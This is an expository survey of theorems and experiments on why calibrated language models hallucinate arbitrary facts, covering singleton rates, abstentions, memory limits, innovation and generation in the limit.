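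This is right for lunches, but the sparsity term can be large when each fact has few false versions. A birthday has only 364, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is useless unless the singleton rate is higher than that. At 90 per cent confidence the term falls to 0.08. The weakness comes from the method of proof, because a model that guesses an unknown birthday is still wrong 364 times in 365.

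### Why the bound holds

The proof starts from the fact that the model never saw any of the falsehoods in training. The training documents contain only truths, so every false factoid is among the unseen ones. Write q for the model's distribution over factoids, p for the source's, and U for the set of unseen factoids. Then

hallucination rate = q(U) − q(unseen truths)

We still have to show that q(U) is about as large as the missing mass p(U), and that very little of q(U) falls on the unseen truths.

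If the model is calibrated, q is the averaged version of p, in which the factoids in each group share their probability equally. Averaging moves probability only within a group, so the total for a group that contains only unseen factoids stays the same. Some groups may also contain facts from the corpus, but this usually makes little difference. In a group of a thousand seen facts and a billion unseen factoids, averaging gives the seen facts only about a millionth of the group's probability. A calibrated model must therefore give the unseen factoids nearly all of the missing mass. If the model is miscalibrated, q(U) can fall short by at most the miscalibration, which is measured as total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions on any set.

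The proof needs regular probabilities for this step. Suppose one unseen fact is very common in the source and shares a group with just three seen facts. Averaging then spreads its probability over all four, so three quarters of it goes to the seen facts. A calibrated model could then give the unseen factoids much less than the missing mass.

Das and Srivastava point out that without this assumption, Kalai and Vempala's allowance for sparsity grows with the size of the corpus. In the worked example it would be a million times larger, 300 instead of 0.0003, and the bound would guarantee nothing. They show that hallucination can nevertheless persist however large the corpus is. From a simpler condition, which they call innovation, they derive a bound that needs only regular facts and doesn't weaken as the corpus grows. However, this bound divides the missing mass by a number larger than the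 total number of facts, so the rate it guarantees is usually tiny.

The probability on unseen truths is small because the model cannot distinguish them from unseen falsehoods. Every unseen factoid has the same small chance of being true. Whether the model spreads its probability over millions of unseen factoids or puts it all on one, the average share that lands on a truth is no larger than the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations.

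These arguments concern averages over the possible sources. On average, the probability that averaging moves to seen facts plus the probability on unseen truths is at most twice the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches 150 times its average in at most one case out of 150, and 150 times 2 gives the constant 300. Replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate adds the term 7/√n and fails in at most one case out of 300. Together, the two steps fail in at most 1 per cent of cases.

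Without the calibration requirement, a model could avoid hallucinating by only reproducing its training documents. Such a model assigns no probability to unseen factoids, while the source assigns them the whole missing mass. Its miscalibration is therefore at least as large as the missing mass, so the lower bound on its hallucination rate falls to about zero.

### What the singletons show

The theorem allows a model to be right about the facts it saw once, though many readers think otherwise. Kalai and colleagues encourage the misreading when they write that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts, which sounds as if both figures refer to the same birthdays. A fact that appears once is in the corpus, so it is true, and a model that repeats it correctly has not hallucinated.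 In the earlier example, a model could state Dina's birthday correctly every time. Her birthday matters only because it suggests that the source contains other people whose birthdays the ten documents do not give.

Real models may well forget facts they saw only once, but the theorem holds whether or not they do.

Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every fact in the corpus. When it writes, it picks an unseen factoid at random with a probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise picks a memorised fact at random. With a singleton rate of 0.20, at most 20 per cent of its documents are false. It reproduces all the singletons correctly, and every error it makes concerns something that is not in the corpus. With a million training documents, its miscalibration is also small, at most 0.0074 in at least 99 samples out of 100.

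Kalai and Vempala use this program to show that a much stronger theorem is impossible. Since a nearly calibrated program can keep its hallucination rate down to the singleton rate, no lower bound that holds for all such programs can be much higher than that rate. A calibrated model can still hallucinate far more often, as the one that gives every factoid the same probability does. They add that their program is neither efficient nor a good language model.

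The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, but editing the corpus to lower the rate does not reduce the missing mass. If developers deleted every document with a singleton fact, the rate would drop to zero, but the missing mass would increase because the corpus would now omit those facts too. Duplicating the whole corpus would also bring the rate to zero, but it would add no information. In both cases the training documents are no longer independent draws from the source, so the theorem doesn't apply.

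The same caution applies to real corpora, because developers work hard to remove duplicates. Kalai and Vempala mention this as one reason why many facts might appear only once even in a corpus that covers most of the web. But removing a second copy of a document can turn a repeated fact into a singleton without removing any fact from the corpus, so a count of singletons made after deduplication may overestimate the missing mass.

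Kalai and Vempala have a better reason to expect singletons in large corpora. Many collections have a few very common items and many rare ones, and the share that appears exactly once often stays about the same as the collection grows. The minutes of public meetings, for instance, are full of unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. If that share holds, more data would cover more facts without reducing the share of new ones in the next batch.

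### Facts that the theorem exempts

The bound applies separately to different types of fact, with slightly larger error terms. Suppose posts about lunch make up 1 per cent of the corpus, and half of them report a lunch that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate for lunches is then 0.5 per cent of all documents, so a calibrated model must write false lunch reports in about 0.5 per cent of its documents. If it writes lunch reports as often as people do, about half of them will be false. Kalai and Vempala use the figure of one half as an illustration and do not measure it.

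For facts that the corpus repeats, the missing mass is low and the theorem requires few errors or none. Kalai and Vempala think that references to books and articles are facts of this kind. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on their CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. Only papers from the last day or so are likely to be missing. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. In one instance, lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine after they submitted legal research that cited nonexistent cases.

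If Kalai and Vempala are right about how often references recur, these errors must have another cause. They suggest limited capacity, since even a model with many more parameters than there are articles has to store a great deal besides titles. In that case, letting the model consult a database while it writes would help, even if the database were built entirely from its training data. Such a database would not help with facts missing from that data, like what someone had for lunch.

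The theorem also does not apply to systematic facts, such as 17 being less than 124,398. Regularity fails for them because the corpus contains clues about which unseen inequalities are true. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. They would like models to recognise, as people do, that one can make up a new inequality but not a new book title, and they think current models may already be able to represent the difference.

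Many facts fall between these extremes. A chemist can have good reasons to expect that a certain compound exists without being sure. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that sparsity and regularity together leave almost no probability for unseen truths, so a model in Kalai and Vempala's setting could practically never discover anything. They keep regularity for most unseen statements but add a "frontier" of conjectures, each of which has a chance between α and β of being true, given the corpus. For every falsehood that a model states about the frontier, it should make between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries on average. That is one discovery per hallucination if every conjecture has an even chance of being true, and one for every nine hallucinations if each has a one-in-ten chance.

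Discoveries also have to come from the missing mass, because a fact in the training documents is not new. Uzunoglu and colleagues use this to prove that a well-calibrated model's discovery rate is at most about β times the singleton rate. They also derive a lower limit, proportional to the singleton rate and to the share of the model's unseen statements that it draws from the frontier. If all of the model's guesses are about arbitrary facts, the lower limit is zero.

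## Does the argument survive prompts, abstentions and imperfect models?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns a model that writes documents without a prompt. Chatbots answer questions, can reply "I don't know", and don't retain all of their training data. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to prompts, abstentions and weak models in a preprint of September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They compare writing valid text with recognising it.

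### From writing to classifying

Every plausible text belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors. For hallucination, an error is a text containing at least one plausible falsehood, and an abstention counts as valid. The training text contains no errors. A hypothetical test draws half of its items from the same source as the training text and the other half at random from E. The task is to label each item as valid or not.

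A language model can take this test without further training, because it gives every text a probability. We count a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that it mislabels. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the source's text above it.

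Suppose the source writes equally often about the birthdays of 100 people, so there are 100 true claims and 36,400 false ones, and the corpus contains 80 of the birthdays. The model has memorised those 80 and writes each of them 1 per cent of the time. It spreads the remaining 20 per cent of its probability evenly over the 7,300 possible claims about the other 20 people, so each claim gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore rejects all 7,300 claims, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 are a fifth of the valid items, which make up half the test, so the classifier's error rate is 10 per cent. The theorem's lower bound is twice that rate, minus |V|/|E|, minus δ. Here |V|/|E| is 0.003, and δ is zero because the model and the source both put 80 per cent of their probability on the claims the classifier accepts. At least 19.7 per cent of the model's output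 must therefore be false, and the actual figure is 19.9 per cent.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier accepts every text, so its only mistakes are accepting errors. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The total probability that the model writes one of these errors is therefore at least twice what they add to the classifier's misclassification rate.

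Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Valid texts make up half of the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of the source's text below the threshold. The model's output below the threshold differs from that share by at most δ. Very little of this output can be valid, because at most |V| valid texts lie below the threshold, each with probability at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest is false. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

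The proof doesn't use sparsity or regularity. Like the 2024 theorem, it applies however a program produces its text. Hallucination therefore cannot be caused entirely by openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which a model without the date cannot continue truthfully.

Despite this generality, the bound implies errors only if the misclassification rate is high, and one has to show that separately for each type of text. The classifier in the theorem uses only the model's probabilities and one threshold, which qualifies Kalai and colleagues' summary that generating is harder than classifying. Another program might recognise false texts much better, and the model would still write as many of them.

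### Why training should make δ small

Take a trained model, multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, and divide every probability by the new total so that they again add up to one. If a share P of the source's text and a share Q of the model's output lie above the threshold, the cross-entropy loss changes by

−P log s + log(sQ + 1 − Q)

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is Q − P, and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. For example, if Q is 0.9 and P is 0.8, the slope is 0.1. The best value of s is 0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.044 nats.

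This argument assumes that the network can make roughly this adjustment and that training continues until it has. Kalai and colleagues expect any sufficiently flexible network to meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because the adjustment gains only 0.044 nats over a whole text, and would gain only 0.0003 if Q were 0.81 instead of 0.9. Training may well leave a δ of one or two percentage points, but that hardly weakens the bound.

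A small δ is also easier to achieve than the calibration in the 2024 theorem, because δ compares only one pair of numbers. Kalai and colleagues point out that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing the shares of training texts and generated texts that lie above the threshold. But the auditor would need to know |E|, which is easy to determine for birthdays and infeasible for essays.

### Birthdays with prompts and abstentions

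With prompts, each question has its own valid and erroneous responses, and the training examples are questions paired with good responses. The bound keeps its form, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. Kalai and colleagues assume that users ask the same questions that appear in the training examples, in the same proportions. They admit this is unrealistic and think error rates would be higher without this assumption.

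They then apply the bound to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible ones, such as the 365 dates. The people who wrote the training examples answer correctly with a probability that may differ from question to question, and otherwise write "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, however many others abstain, and the singleton rate is the number of such questions divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

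error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated learning program whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the two results give:

| Training examples | Least possible error rate, if δ = 0 | Most errors the calibrated program makes |
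|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no limit | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |

With N = 10,000 examples, the term that depends on N is 0.90, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. With 100 million examples, the term falls to 0.015, and the model's rate of false answers must be at least 18 per cent minus δ.

The 2024 theorem was nearly useless for birthdays at this confidence level because it subtracted 300/364. The new theorem subtracts only 2/364 but needs far more data. At a million examples, its sampling term is 0.118, compared with 0.007 in the 2024 theorem.

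The proof relies on the learning program having no information about the answers missing from its training examples, so we can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Consider one missing birthday and one of the 365 dates. If the classifier rejects the date, it is wrong with probability 1/365, and the right answer carries half the weight in the test. If it accepts the date, it is wrong with probability 364/365, but each wrong date carries only 1/728 of the weight. Multiplying probability by weight gives an expected error of 1/730 in both cases. Summed over the 365 dates, the expected misclassification rate is one half, whatever the classifier does. The bound doubles this rate, so the questions with missing answers add their full weight to it. This weight is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

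As in the 2024 theorem, the singleton rate is a share of the training examples, not of the people in them. The error rate is a share of all responses, so both totals include abstentions. If 60 per cent of the examples say "I don't know" and 20 per cent are singletons, only 40 per cent give a date. A calibrated model that abstains as often as the writers did will then give false dates in about 20 per cent of its responses, or about half of the responses that give a date.

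### Learning to write "I don't know"

A model won't necessarily abstain when it lacks an answer, even if its training text contained plenty of abstentions. The calibrated program that Kalai and colleagues construct for their proof shows why. Suppose that writers asked for a person's birthday give the date 90 per cent of the time and say that they don't know it 10 per cent of the time. For a person whose birthday is missing from the training examples, the program outputs "I don't know" 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a date at random, so almost 90 per cent of its responses are false. For a person whose birthday it has memorised, it outputs "I don't know" just as often, although it could always have given the date.

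Maximum likelihood treats "I don't know" as one more string to predict, and how often that string appears in the training text depends on what the writers knew. For example, a man's sister knows his birthday and never abstains when she writes about it, but if her message is not in the corpus, the model cannot learn the date from it. The loss still rewards the model for abstaining as rarely as people like her do.

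Adding abstentions at random doesn't help much. If developers replaced half of the answers in the corpus with "I don't know", the calibrated program would abstain on half of all questions, including those it could answer. It would state fewer false dates, but also fewer true ones. Some birthdays would also drop out of the corpus, and the program would have to guess them.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that including abstentions in the training corpus would not resolve most hallucinations. Their theorem supports this for abstentions that reflect what the writers didn't know, but it doesn't rule out that abstentions would help if developers added them where the model lacks the answer. Developers can identify what a particular model has failed to learn only after training it.

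### Models that cannot represent the answer

A high misclassification rate can also come from a model that is too crude for its task. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a trigram model has to finish two sentences that break off after "completely out of", one about a woman that should end with "her mind" and one about a man that should end with "his mind". The model uses only the previous two words, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If that probability is 0.7, the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time in the first sentence and 70 per cent in the second. The average is one half whatever the probability, provided the two sentences are equally common and the model always writes one of the two endings. More training data would not reduce this error.

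Kalai and colleagues derive the same figure from a more general theorem for questions with exactly one correct answer and at least C choices:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible misclassification rate

The last factor is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve by thresholding a model of the given type. For the trigram model, C is 2 and the best such classifier is no better than chance, so the bound is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. The bound does not include δ, so it holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

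In a more recent case, from May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that V3 was a poor model for the task, assuming the two models had similar training data. They add that the question may be unlike anything in that data.

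The bound also covers questions whose answers are fully determined but too hard to compute. Suppose a model has to decrypt a message without the key, and no practical program can tell correct decryptions from wrong ones. If the model is calibrated and gives answers as often as its training examples do, it will almost always be wrong.

Poor representation may also cause invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain. Kalai and colleagues suggest this cause but do not estimate how many errors it should produce.

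### Facts that do not fit in memory

Limited memory is one form of poor representation, and its cost can be calculated. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them but can keep only B bits of information. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) × (least recall error at B/M bits per fact) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

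The first part comes from answers that the learner saw but could not store exactly. Storing a birthday exactly takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If the learner has only half that many bits per birthday, then even with the best possible code it gets wrong 39 per cent of the birthdays it saw. The second part is the familiar guessing on questions whose answers the learner never saw.

Wang and colleagues tested this by teaching invented facts to Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They kept the original network fixed and trained only a small add-on, whose size they varied. For each add-on size, errors on the taught facts rose as the number of facts grew, but larger add-ons could take more facts before errors rose. Wang and colleagues do not claim that more data must make a model worse overall, since an ideal learner could ignore facts it has no room for.

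Wang and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the learner must answer every question and has a list of the questions it has seen, which doesn't count toward its memory. A learner that could abstain might store half of the birthdays exactly and decline to give the rest, but it would need some of its memory to record which ones it had stored.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study this problem of telling stored facts from everything else. They imagine a huge number of plausible claims, of which a few, chosen at random, are true. Every true claim appears in training, and the model may count any other claim as false. The missing mass is therefore zero, so Kalai and Vempala's theorem would not require any errors. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and its loss is −ln(confidence) for a true claim and −ln(1 − confidence) for a false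 one.

With unlimited memory, the model could give every true claim a confidence of 1 and every false one a confidence of 0. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited and true claims are very rare, the best model gives the same high confidence, say 0.9, to every fact and to a small share of the false claims, and gives zero to the rest. Forgetting some facts or giving doubtful claims a middling confidence is not optimal. The best model needs log₂(1/share) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, one false claim in 1,024 gets the same confidence as a fact.

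That share can hide many falsehoods. If there are a million plausible false references for every real one, a model with 10 bits per reference still gives almost a thousand false ones the same confidence as each real one. It would need roughly 20 bits to reduce that number to about one. No confidence threshold can remove the false references afterwards, because any threshold that rejects them also rejects every real one.

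The mathematics resembles that of a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items belong to a set using less space than a full list would need. A lookup returns a match for every item in the set, but also for some items that were never added.

The result depends on the logarithmic loss, which is infinite for a true claim with a confidence of zero. Forgetting a fact outright is therefore never affordable. If the model only has to accept or reject each claim, it can trade lost facts for fewer false ones. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a formula for this trade. For a model that accepts a share a of the facts and stores R nats about each, the share of false claims it accepts is at least

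exp(−(R + h(a))/a)

where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). Ten bits are 6.93 nats. A model that accepts every fact must then accept at least one false claim in 1,024, as before. If it accepts only half of the facts, the limit falls to about one in 4 million. So a model with the same memory could invent far less if it forgot more, but the logarithmic loss favours the model that forgets nothing. This is again a preference for covering everything true at the cost of including some things that are false, although here the loss also penalises confidence in false claims directly.

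Guo and Li checked the prediction by training small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some strings outside the set the same high scores as those inside it. Giving true strings more weight in the loss made the networks recognise them more confidently but also accept many more false ones. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 facts that were either random 13-digit codes or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The results were within 14 to 22 per cent of the theoretical minimum memory for the errors the model made. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

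The ISBN experiment comes closest to testing invented references, but the model only had to judge whether a number was real, not write one. The experiment also used a different loss from pretraining, where the model never sees false claims labelled as false. Limited memory is a well-supported reason why models can get facts wrong even when the corpus contains them, but the share of chatbots' invented references that it explains is therefore still unknown.

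Guo and Li argue that even in a model with billions of parameters, arbitrary facts such as book titles get only part of the capacity, because grammar and reasoning reduce the training loss much more and take precedence. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for a model with a fixed information budget, in which storing general rules leaves less room for facts that no rule determines. In their experiments, adding facts that followed from rules did not necessarily make the model better at telling arbitrary facts from falsehoods, and more complex rules could increase the capacity it needed for them. This competition affected larger models less.

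## Would a model that gave up calibration stop hallucinating?

Giving up calibration would not in itself stop a model from hallucinating. Kalai, Vempala and their colleagues proved that models close to calibrated must make errors. Their result does not apply to badly calibrated models, some of which avoid falsehoods altogether. But a model's truthfulness depends on whether it makes claims that were absent from its training text, and whether it can tell which of those claims are true.

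### Two models that never err

A model that memorises an error-free corpus and only repeats it never errs. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful one, which uses a table to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator to work out well-formed sums, such as 3 + 8. It outputs "I don't know" in all other cases.

Both models are badly miscalibrated, the memorising one by at least the missing mass. Suppose users ask equally often about the birthdays of 100 people, the source of the training text always gives the date, and the table contains 80 of the dates. The table answers those 80 correctly and abstains on the other 20. The threshold in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues is then 1/364. All of the table's output lies above it, but only 80 per cent of the source's text does, because the source also gives the 20 dates missing from the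 table. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is therefore 0.20. The classifier wrongly rejects the 20 missing dates, which gives it an error rate of 10 per cent. The lower bound on false answers is 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.20, which is just below zero, so the theorem allows a model with no errors.

Now suppose the model answers "14 March" where the table abstained, and none of the 20 people was born on that day. All of its output is again above the threshold, as is 80 per cent of the source's text, so δ is still 0.20. But a fifth of its answers are now false, so this model hallucinates and the table does not, even though the two are equally miscalibrated.

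### Innovation

In a May 2026 preprint, Das and Srivastava look for the simplest property that makes a model's hallucinations unavoidable. They propose innovation, the probability that the model assigns to statements outside its training data. The model that guesses "14 March" innovates in 20 per cent of its answers. The memorising model never innovates, and neither does the table, if we leave out its calculator and count "I don't know" as part of the training data.

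In Kalai and Vempala's setting, with at most K facts and all unseen statements equally likely to be true, Das and Srivastava prove three links:

- A model that hallucinates must innovate, because its training data contain no false statements to repeat.
- A calibrated model must innovate if there is any missing mass at all. It gives each fact the average probability of some group that includes that fact, and this average is above zero. At least one of these facts is missing from the corpus.
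- A model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. Take any unseen statement that the model might write. At most K of the unseen statements are facts, so the chance that this one is a fact is at most K/|U|, where |U| is the number of unseen statements.

With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that chance is one in a million.

The third link also has a version for rates. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

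hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100K/|U|)

In the same example the bracket is 0.9999, so if 20 per cent of a model's output is new, at least 19.998 per cent of its output is false. A second bound holds with even higher probability, 1 − K/|U|, but guarantees only that the false share of output is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1, which is about two in ten million here. Its proof has two cases. If the model spreads probability thinly over new statements, the few facts among them cannot account for all of it. If the model puts a lot of probability on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

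The size of the corpus does not appear in either bound. A larger corpus moves some facts from the unseen statements to the seen ones, but nearly everything still unseen is false, so a new statement is about as risky as before. More data therefore reduces hallucination only if it makes the model innovate less. This can happen in a calibrated model, because the missing mass falls as the corpus grows. A model that still filled a fifth of its output with new statements would hallucinate at almost that rate. Das and Srivastava suggest that the same reasoning applies to a model that can search a database. The database can be counted as part of the corpus, and the combined system still innovates whenever it makes a statement found in neither the training data nor the database.

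A developer with access to the training data can measure innovation by counting how many generated statements are absent from the data. Das and Srivastava did this for simple models, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews, that predict each word from the one to six words before it. A human judge and four language models decided whether the generated texts made sense as reviews, and the share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. The judges did not check whether the claims in the texts were true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

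### Truths that a model can infer

The close match between innovation and hallucination depends heavily on the assumptions. Since a "fact" here is anything the source might produce, even a correct conclusion counts as a hallucination if the source would never state it. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts matters even more, because it prevents a model from inferring which of them are facts.

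The calculator shows that, without it, a model can innovate and still be right. The calculator can output 3,817 + 2,956 = 6,773 even if this sum appears nowhere in the training data.

Kalai and Vempala's looser assumption lets an unseen statement be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. Under this assumption, Das and Srivastava's lower bound on the probability of hallucination falls from 1 − K/|U| to 1 − rK/|U|. If one unseen statement in a million is a fact, the bound is still 99.999 per cent when r is 10. But a statement that follows with certainty from a rule is a million times as likely to be true as the average one, and when r is a million the bound is zero.

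Innovation therefore leads to hallucination when the new statements concern arbitrary facts. A chatbot also writes many new sentences that reword familiar facts or follow from them. Das and Srivastava suggest counting a statement as new only if its meaning is far from that of every training statement. This would exclude rewordings, but a correct inference could still count as an innovation.

### Generation in the limit

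Other theoretical work studies what a program can achieve when the examples do contain clues about what else is valid. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game between an algorithm and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, which can stand for the set of valid statements. The adversary secretly chooses one language from a list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not revealed. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to a particular language on the list, but nobody tells it which language the adversary chose or whether its outputs are valid.

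Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm produces only valid outputs after finitely many steps, for every countable list, meaning a list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can identify the true language under the same conditions.

In one of their examples, the languages are evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers. Some have a smallest number and continue upwards, while others continue in both directions. Once the adversary has revealed 5 and 8, the algorithm can safely output 11, 14 and 17, because every sequence that contains 5 and 8 also contains these. But it may never identify the true sequence, because a number smaller than any revealed so far could always appear.

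The task becomes harder if each sequence can also include a finite number of stray values. No output is then certain to be valid, because all the numbers revealed so far might be strays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan take the two largest numbers so far and add their difference to the larger one. If the true language is 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus the stray 57, and the adversary has revealed 10, 20 and 57, this rule gives 94, which is wrong. Once the adversary has revealed two multiples of ten above 57, such as 60 and 70, every later output is right.

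For lists in general, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm considers more of the list at each step. It marks every language that fits all the strings so far and lies entirely inside all the fitting languages before it, so each marked language lies within the previous one. After a finite number of steps the true language is marked and stays marked, which means the last marked language is either the true one or a part of it. The algorithm outputs a string from that last language. The simpler method of using the first fitting language can get stuck on one that is too large, because strings from the true language will never rule it out.

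Every output is new, so this algorithm innovates at each step, yet it eventually stops making errors. This is compatible with Das and Srivastava's theorem because the list makes some unseen strings far more likely to be valid than others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result gives no general limit on how many errors the algorithm makes before it stops making them. They prove only for finite lists that the errors stop after a number of examples fixed in advance.

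The theorem does not cover arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If there are infinitely many people and each could have been born on any date, the possible combinations of birthdays are too numerous to put in a numbered list. An adversary can also make every guess by any algorithm wrong: whenever the algorithm outputs a date for a new person, the adversary assigns that person a different date and reveals it next.

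### Validity against breadth

The algorithm achieves valid outputs by leaving out much of the language. Given 5 and 8, the rule for evenly spaced sequences continues upwards and never outputs 2 or −1, even if both are valid. In the general algorithm, the early outputs come from languages that are too broad, and the later ones may come from a smaller and smaller part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase to hallucination and the later one to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

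*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that the trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering all valid output is unavoidable for most lists of candidate languages. The training examples are random draws from a distribution that covers the whole true language. A generator is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid goes to zero as the sample grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string goes to one. The paper proves that no generator that writes one token at a time can have both properties for a list whose languages cannot be identified from examples.

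The proof shows that a generator with both properties could be used to identify the true language, which is impossible for these lists. Such a generator could output every valid string, except perhaps those in its training data, and no invalid ones. If it writes token by token, an algorithm can work out whether it could ever output a particular string, and could use this as a test of validity to identify the language. In the example of the number sequences, the generator would have to continue downwards from 5 and stop at the smallest valid number, if there is one, but no finite sample is enough to determine whether there is.

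Kalavasis and colleagues note that the forward KL divergence is infinite when a generator lacks breadth, and the reverse KL is infinite when it is inconsistent. For these lists, no amount of data lets a token-by-token generator reliably keep both finite.

The theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate, unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, because it counts a model as inconsistent if it can output any false string, however rarely. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much of the language a model must omit if it may hallucinate at a given rate. They show that two weaker goals are also impossible for these lists, at least for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. One goal is to make no errors while omitting only a finite number of valid strings. The other allows errors and omissions, as long as the set of possible outputs stays closer to the true language than to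 any other on the list.

Later work removed the restriction to particular kinds of generator. Charikar and Pabbaraju's *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) built a list for which no generator achieves both properties. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the result to all lists that fail a variant of Angluin's condition for identifying languages. However, Kalavasis and colleagues report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have designed an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating while covering a substantial fraction of the language.

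A generator can achieve both properties for every countable list if its training data also include strings labelled as invalid. In the sequence that contains 5 and 8 at a spacing of three, a label marking −4 as invalid shows that the sequence has a smallest number. Kalavasis and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining. Such labels help much less with arbitrary facts, since ruling out one date for a stranger's birthday still leaves 364.

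### What a learner must assume

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies how much a learner must know about the facts in advance. It does not require the learner to be calibrated, and the training examples are again all true.

Wu and colleagues begin with a learner that must choose between two given models, one of which never hallucinates. In the simplest case, neither model writes anything found in the training data, so the examples don't help the learner choose. In a more realistic case, the possible statements form two regions, and each model writes only statements from its own region. One region consists entirely of facts, while the other contains a large but finite number of isolated facts. Half of the training examples come from each region, and unless some examples repeat, the learner cannot tell which region is which. They prove that, for any sample size, there are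 sources of training data for which the learner chooses the wrong model more than a third of the time, after which everything it writes is false.

The learner can succeed if it can construct its own distribution and the set of facts belongs to a known class of limited complexity. Wu and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of statements that the class can mark as true or false in every possible combination. If the valid numbers are all those below some unknown cut-off, the VC dimension is 1, because a larger number can never be valid when a smaller one isn't. For the arbitrary birthdays of 100 people, the VC dimension is 100, because one claim about each person can be true or false independently of the others.

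The number of examples needed to guarantee a low hallucination rate is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted rate. A model can therefore learn an unknown cut-off from few examples, but guaranteeing a low rate on arbitrary birthdays requires more examples than there are people.

Wu and colleagues' learner keeps every set of facts that fits its examples. It then picks the most informative distribution that would rarely hallucinate, whichever of these sets is true. One way to measure informativeness is the share of output outside the training examples, which is Das and Srivastava's innovation rate. By this measure, the learner innovates at least as much as its source and still rarely hallucinates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not computationally efficient.

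### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucinating, however it is trained. They treat a language model as one computable function and the truth as another, and count any difference between the two as a hallucination. No model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver must sometimes hallucinate. They argue that this also holds in the real world, because the real world contains their formal world and is more complicated.

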